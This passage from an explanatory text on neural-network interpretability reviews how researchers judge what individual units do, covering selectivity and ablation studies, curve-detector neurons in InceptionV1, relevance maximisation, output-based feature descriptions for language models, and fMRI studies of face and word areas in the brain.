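selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

Here μ₁ is the unit's average activation for the class that excites it most, and μ₂ is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 6 for dogs and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. The team then fixed each unit's activation at zero and measured how much the network's error increased.

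In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity had almost no relation to how much damage removing it did (a correlation of 0.095), and removing many highly selective units made very little difference. In a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories, more selective units tended to matter less (a correlation of −0.428). Most of that correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a network trained on ImageNet, selective units were no more important than the rest.

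Morcos and colleagues warned that analysing highly selective units, or using activation maximisation to find their preferred images, may be misleading. They also suggested that selective units might harm a network. This was partly because batch normalisation, a training technique that makes networks depend less on single units, also makes the units less selective. But they tested only selectivity for classes, and acknowledged that the results might not hold for features. A unit that responds to fur or curves is active for many classes, so it can have low class selectivity and still be easy to describe.

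Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, also removed single units, but measured accuracy for each class separately. One unit in an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% for youth hostels and by 15% for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the "waterfall" class by 50%. When units in the last convolutional layer were removed one at a time, more than half of the removals lowered accuracy by over 10% for at least one class.

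Both sets of results can be right, because overall accuracy is an average over classes. With 365 equally common classes, a loss of 23 percentage points on one class lowers the average by 23/365, or about 0.06 points. A unit whose removal lowers accuracy on every class by half a point lowers the average by 0.5 points, about eight times as much. Specialised units therefore look unimportant when researchers measure only overall accuracy. Zhou and colleagues found this pattern in their own network, where removing a more selective unit reduced overall accuracy less but reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more.

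The averaging explains less when there are few classes. With ten classes, a 23-point drop in accuracy on one class would lower overall accuracy by 2.3 points, which is easy to notice. Two of the three networks that Morcos and colleagues studied had only ten classes, and Zhou's team didn't repeat those experiments.

Taking the largest loss among 365 classes also exaggerates the effect somewhat, since a few classes will lose accuracy by chance. But chance should produce gains of about the same size, and the gains were slight. Removing random mixtures of units also damaged any one class less than removing single units did.

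The same study tested how well a unit's preferences predict its role. The team scored how well each unit matched 1,198 labelled concepts, using the overlap measure from Network Dissection. They then trained a simple program to predict from these scores which class the network's performance would drop most on if the unit were removed. After training on three networks, the program was right for 39% of the units in two others. This is far better than guessing among 365 classes, so what excites a unit is some evidence of its role. But the program was wrong about most units, though some of its errors may be near misses, such as choosing "bedroom" when performance dropped slightly more on "youth hostel".

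How much a single unit matters also depends on training. When the team trained a network with half of a layer's channels switched off at random in each round, information about particular classes spread across the layer. Removing any one unit then did much less damage, and fewer units matched a concept.

### Ski resorts, trees and doors

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues removed groups of units from the last convolutional layer of another place classifier. The four units that mattered most for "ski resort" matched the concepts snow, mountain, house and tree. The team chose the important units using training photographs and tested their removal on other photographs, so the results don't depend on a lucky selection. The table shows how well the network could tell ski resorts from other places (50% is chance) and how often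 it chose the right one of all 365 classes (0.27% is chance).

| Units removed, out of 512 | Ski resort or not | All classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing just the top four units reduced accuracy for ski resorts to 64.0%. The other classes showed the same pattern, each with its own set of 20 units. These experiments show that accuracy for each class depends mostly on a small group of units, but they don't confirm the units' names. If the "snow" unit really responds to any large white surface, removing it would reduce accuracy for ski resorts just as much. Ablation is needed to find a unit's role, but its name still has to be checked with the tests for descriptions.

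The team also studied a network that generates pictures of churches. A generator's units are active before the picture exists, so a "tree unit" is one that is active where a tree will appear. Removing the 20 units that best matched trees reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3% over 10,000 pictures. The buildings stayed the same, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. Since almost half of the tree pixels remained, other units must also help draw trees.

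The effect of switching units on depends heavily on context. The researchers forced 20 "door" units to a high activation at different places in a picture. On a building, this usually produced a door in a suitable size and style, most easily where there was already a window. In the sky or on a tree, it produced almost nothing. "Door" is a fair name for these units, but a complete account of their role has to include when the rest of the network draws a door.

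### What an ablation can miss

Ablating a neuron can have no effect even if the neuron contributes. Suppose two neurons both respond to fur and the next layer uses only the larger of their activations. Switching off either one changes nothing, because the other still supplies the same value. Someone who tested them one at a time would conclude that the network doesn't use fur. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found this kind of redundancy in a trained network, where several units represented some of the same features. Some units mattered for most classes, others for only a few, and others for none.

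The result also depends on what replaces the neuron's activity. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing activations at their average did more damage than fixing them at zero. Neither value necessarily suits the image the network is processing, so some of the damage may come from putting the network into an unusual state. In 2026, Hesse and colleagues partly avoided this problem by pasting patches into the photograph to lower a neuron's activation. But a patch affects many neurons, so the change in the network's answer isn't due to one neuron alone.

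### Ten neurons that respond to curves

Each method can miss some mistakes, so a stronger case needs several methods to agree. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) used several methods to study ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1, each of which seemed to respond to curved lines at a particular orientation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) explained how these neurons' connections fit the same account. The table lists the main checks and a mistake that each could have revealed.

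| Evidence | Result | Mistake it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesised images | Curves, even with a reward for different images | Naming something that only accompanies curves |
| Photographs at all levels of activation | Clear curves at the top, flawed or tilted ones lower down | A second preference at weaker activations |
| Rotated photographs | As one neuron's activation fades, the next one's rises | Leaving orientation out of the description |
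| Drawn curves and angles | Rounder shapes excite the neurons more | A response to any line at the right angle |
| Incoming weights | Earlier line and curve detectors supply most of the input | A different cause of activity that the images missed |
| Outgoing weights | The next layer uses them for circles, spirals and solid shapes | Activity that later layers don't use |

Many of the photographs that most excited one neuron showed clocks, so someone who looked only at these photographs could have called it a clock detector. But the synthesised images and the drawn curves contained no clocks, and an attribution method traced the neuron's response to the curved edges in the photographs.

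One of the researchers also sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the neuron's activations. His labels matched the strong activations well. The agreement was less clear at weak activations, and most of the images he labelled as curves excited the neuron weakly or not at all. "Curve" at this orientation might therefore be too broad by the standards for testing descriptions. The team attributes the mismatch at least partly to labelling errors, since strong responses are so rare that a few mistakes among the many other images would outnumber them. It also calculated that clear and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's total activity. Some of the remaining images contained faint curves that the researcher had missed, but the team didn't establish how much of the other 45% these explain.

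The incoming weights show how the neuron computes its response. A five-by-five grid of weights connects an earlier curve detector to a later one with the same orientation, and the strong positive weights lie along the curve. The later neuron is therefore most active when the earlier ones detect pieces of a curve in those positions. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that they don't understand the purpose of many smaller weights.

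*Curve Circuits* (2021) describes a small network whose weights the researchers set by hand, without training, to test their understanding of the original network's weights. Its curve neurons responded to drawn curves of different sizes and orientations in roughly the same way as the originals. This is a demanding test, because nobody could choose the weights from a vague account of the neurons. But the comparison used drawn curves, so it doesn't show that the replacement would handle photographs as well.

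The outgoing weights are evidence of the neurons' role, at least as far as the next layer. They don't show how much curves affect the network's final answer, because that also depends on all the later layers.

Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week studying the curve neurons but spent months. InceptionV1 has thousands of neurons, and curves are among the easiest features to study because a program can draw as many as needed. Doing the same for dog heads would require something like a three-dimensional model. The team is less worried about the effort involved because its first impression of the curve neurons was right, and it thinks a glance at the synthesised images and photographs usually reveals a neuron's main function.

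Judging neurons at a glance was less reliable in the next layer. One neuron there looked like a detector for upward-facing curves that also responded, puzzlingly, at two other angles, until photographs showed that it was responding to the tops of cups and pans. The ten neurons also didn't cover all orientations evenly. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find more curve detectors that fill gaps like these, so even a very thorough study of single neurons had missed part of how the network represents curves.

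### Choosing images in which the neuron mattered

Few teams can spend months on ten neurons, but there is a quicker way to include some information about a neuron's role when choosing the images that represent it. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, rank photographs by how much the neuron contributed to a particular output. They call this relevance maximisation, and it works as follows:

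1. Choose a neuron and an output, such as "dog".
2. Run a photograph through the network and take the score for that output.
3. Divide the score among the neurons in the layer before, roughly in proportion to what each contributed. Do the same for each earlier layer until the calculation reaches the chosen neuron. The amount that arrives there is the neuron's relevance.
4. Repeat this for every photograph and keep those with the highest relevance.

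The earlier example shows why this can select different photographs. Suppose that only r, which needs both fur and a snout, raises the score for "dog", and that the calculation divides r in proportion to u and s.

| Photograph | Fur (u) | Snout (s) | r | Relevance of u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur coat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.33 |

The fur coat ranks first by activation, but the dog ranks first by relevance, because the coat's fur had no effect on the answer. If u fed directly into "dog" with a fixed positive weight, its contribution would be its activation times that weight, and the two rankings would be the same. Ranking by relevance therefore adds the most to ranking by activation when a neuron's effect depends on other neurons.

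For a VGG-16 channel the team named "fur", the photographs with the highest relevance for "dog" show what the network uses when it recognises dogs. Choosing another output can produce a different set of photographs for the same channel. The calculation can also continue backwards from the chosen neuron to find which earlier neurons contributed to its activity. For a photograph of a bee-eater, a neuron the team called "animal on branch" received input from neurons for wood and for colourful feathers, so both the branch and the bird contributed.

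Relevance has drawbacks as a guide to naming neurons. Photographs chosen for their relevance to "dog" will tend to show dogs, whatever the neuron responds to, so a fur neuron could look even more like a dog neuron than before. Achtibat and colleagues reduce this problem by showing only the relevant parts of each photograph, but they acknowledge that their names for neurons are subjective. Relevance is also calculated from a rule for dividing up the score, so a high value is a prediction that the neuron matters, which ablation can test.

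### Describing language-model features by their effects

Researchers who study language models have a similar problem. They usually describe a feature from the texts that activate it most, but it is hard to tell from those texts what the model will write when the feature is active. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) proposes two methods that instead describe a feature from the words it makes the model more likely to produce.

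Suppose a feature is active on the names of cities and makes the model more likely to write about the weather. "City names" describes the feature's input and "weather" describes its effect, and both descriptions are correct. Someone needs the first to know when the feature will be active, and the second to steer the model by amplifying it.

The paper therefore tests whether each description predicts what activates the feature and whether it captures the feature's effect on the output. Combining the usual method with the two new ones gave the best results on both tests. Descriptions based on output were often more abstract than those based on input, and sometimes the two together suggested a meaning that neither gave alone.

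For an image classifier, the corresponding description would list the classes whose scores rise or fall when a neuron is active, as the experiments with beds and waterfalls did. This list would be harder to produce for a neuron that slightly affects almost every class.

### Faces, letters and windows in the human brain

Neuroscientists can rarely trace a cell's outgoing connections or switch the cell off in a person, so they often compare its preferred image with what earlier research suggests the area does. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* (Khosla and Wehbe, 2026) makes this comparison for four areas of the human visual cortex. The study used functional MRI, so its results concern voxels rather than single cells.

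For each area, they trained an artificial network from scratch to predict how the area's voxels respond to photographs. The training data contained no object or category names. They then synthesised the images that most excited individual voxels in the model, starting from noise and without an image prior.

| Area | Role suggested by earlier research | Most exciting images |
|---|---|---|
| Fusiform face area | Recognising faces | Face-like arrangements of large and small circles |
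| Extrastriate body area | Perceiving bodies and their posture | Long, curved shapes, somewhat like arms or legs |
| Visual word form area | Recognising letters and words | Lines and curves like pen strokes |
| Retrosplenial cortex | Finding one's way around places | Straight-edged shapes like windows |

The match is encouraging because nobody built these categories into the networks, and the faces can't have come from a generator because the method used no image prior. However, the models only predicted the responses, and the team didn't test these images in a scanner. The match also depends on people who knew the suggested roles judging that some circles looked like a face. It is loosest for the retrosplenial cortex, where the link between windows and navigation isn't obvious.

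Another experiment shows that even a good match can suggest too specific a role. Khosla and Wehbe trained new models for the face and body areas without photographs that contained people. In the model of the face area, 1,935 voxels still matched "head" better than any other concept, compared with 2,192 before, although the overlap was weaker. The most exciting images now showed concentric circles. The researchers conclude that the area is sensitive to general patterns that are typical of faces but also occur elsewhere. If so, the name "face area" might describe what usually excites the area but not what it calculates.

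From the predicted responses of the face area, a simple program could tell which of 20 celebrities a photograph showed 85% of the time, compared with 79% to 80% for the other three areas. The face area therefore carries only slightly more information about identity than the others, and the result doesn't show whether later parts of the brain use that information.

If an area prefers the images a hypothesis predicts, that is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than the result of an intervention, because other hypotheses can predict the same preference. Face-like images could strongly excite the face area whether it identifies faces, directs attention towards them or detects round shapes for several purposes. Much of the original evidence for these areas' roles also came from what excites them. A new study of what excites them can confirm that evidence, but it can't supply the missing evidence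 about what effects their activity has.

To separate the hypotheses, researchers would have to change the area's activity and observe the effect on perception. If stimulating it distorted faces but left words and buildings unchanged, that would support a role in seeing faces. If it distorted other round objects just as much, a more general role would be more likely. But stimulation affects many cells at once, so it would show the role of the area, not of any single neuron in it.
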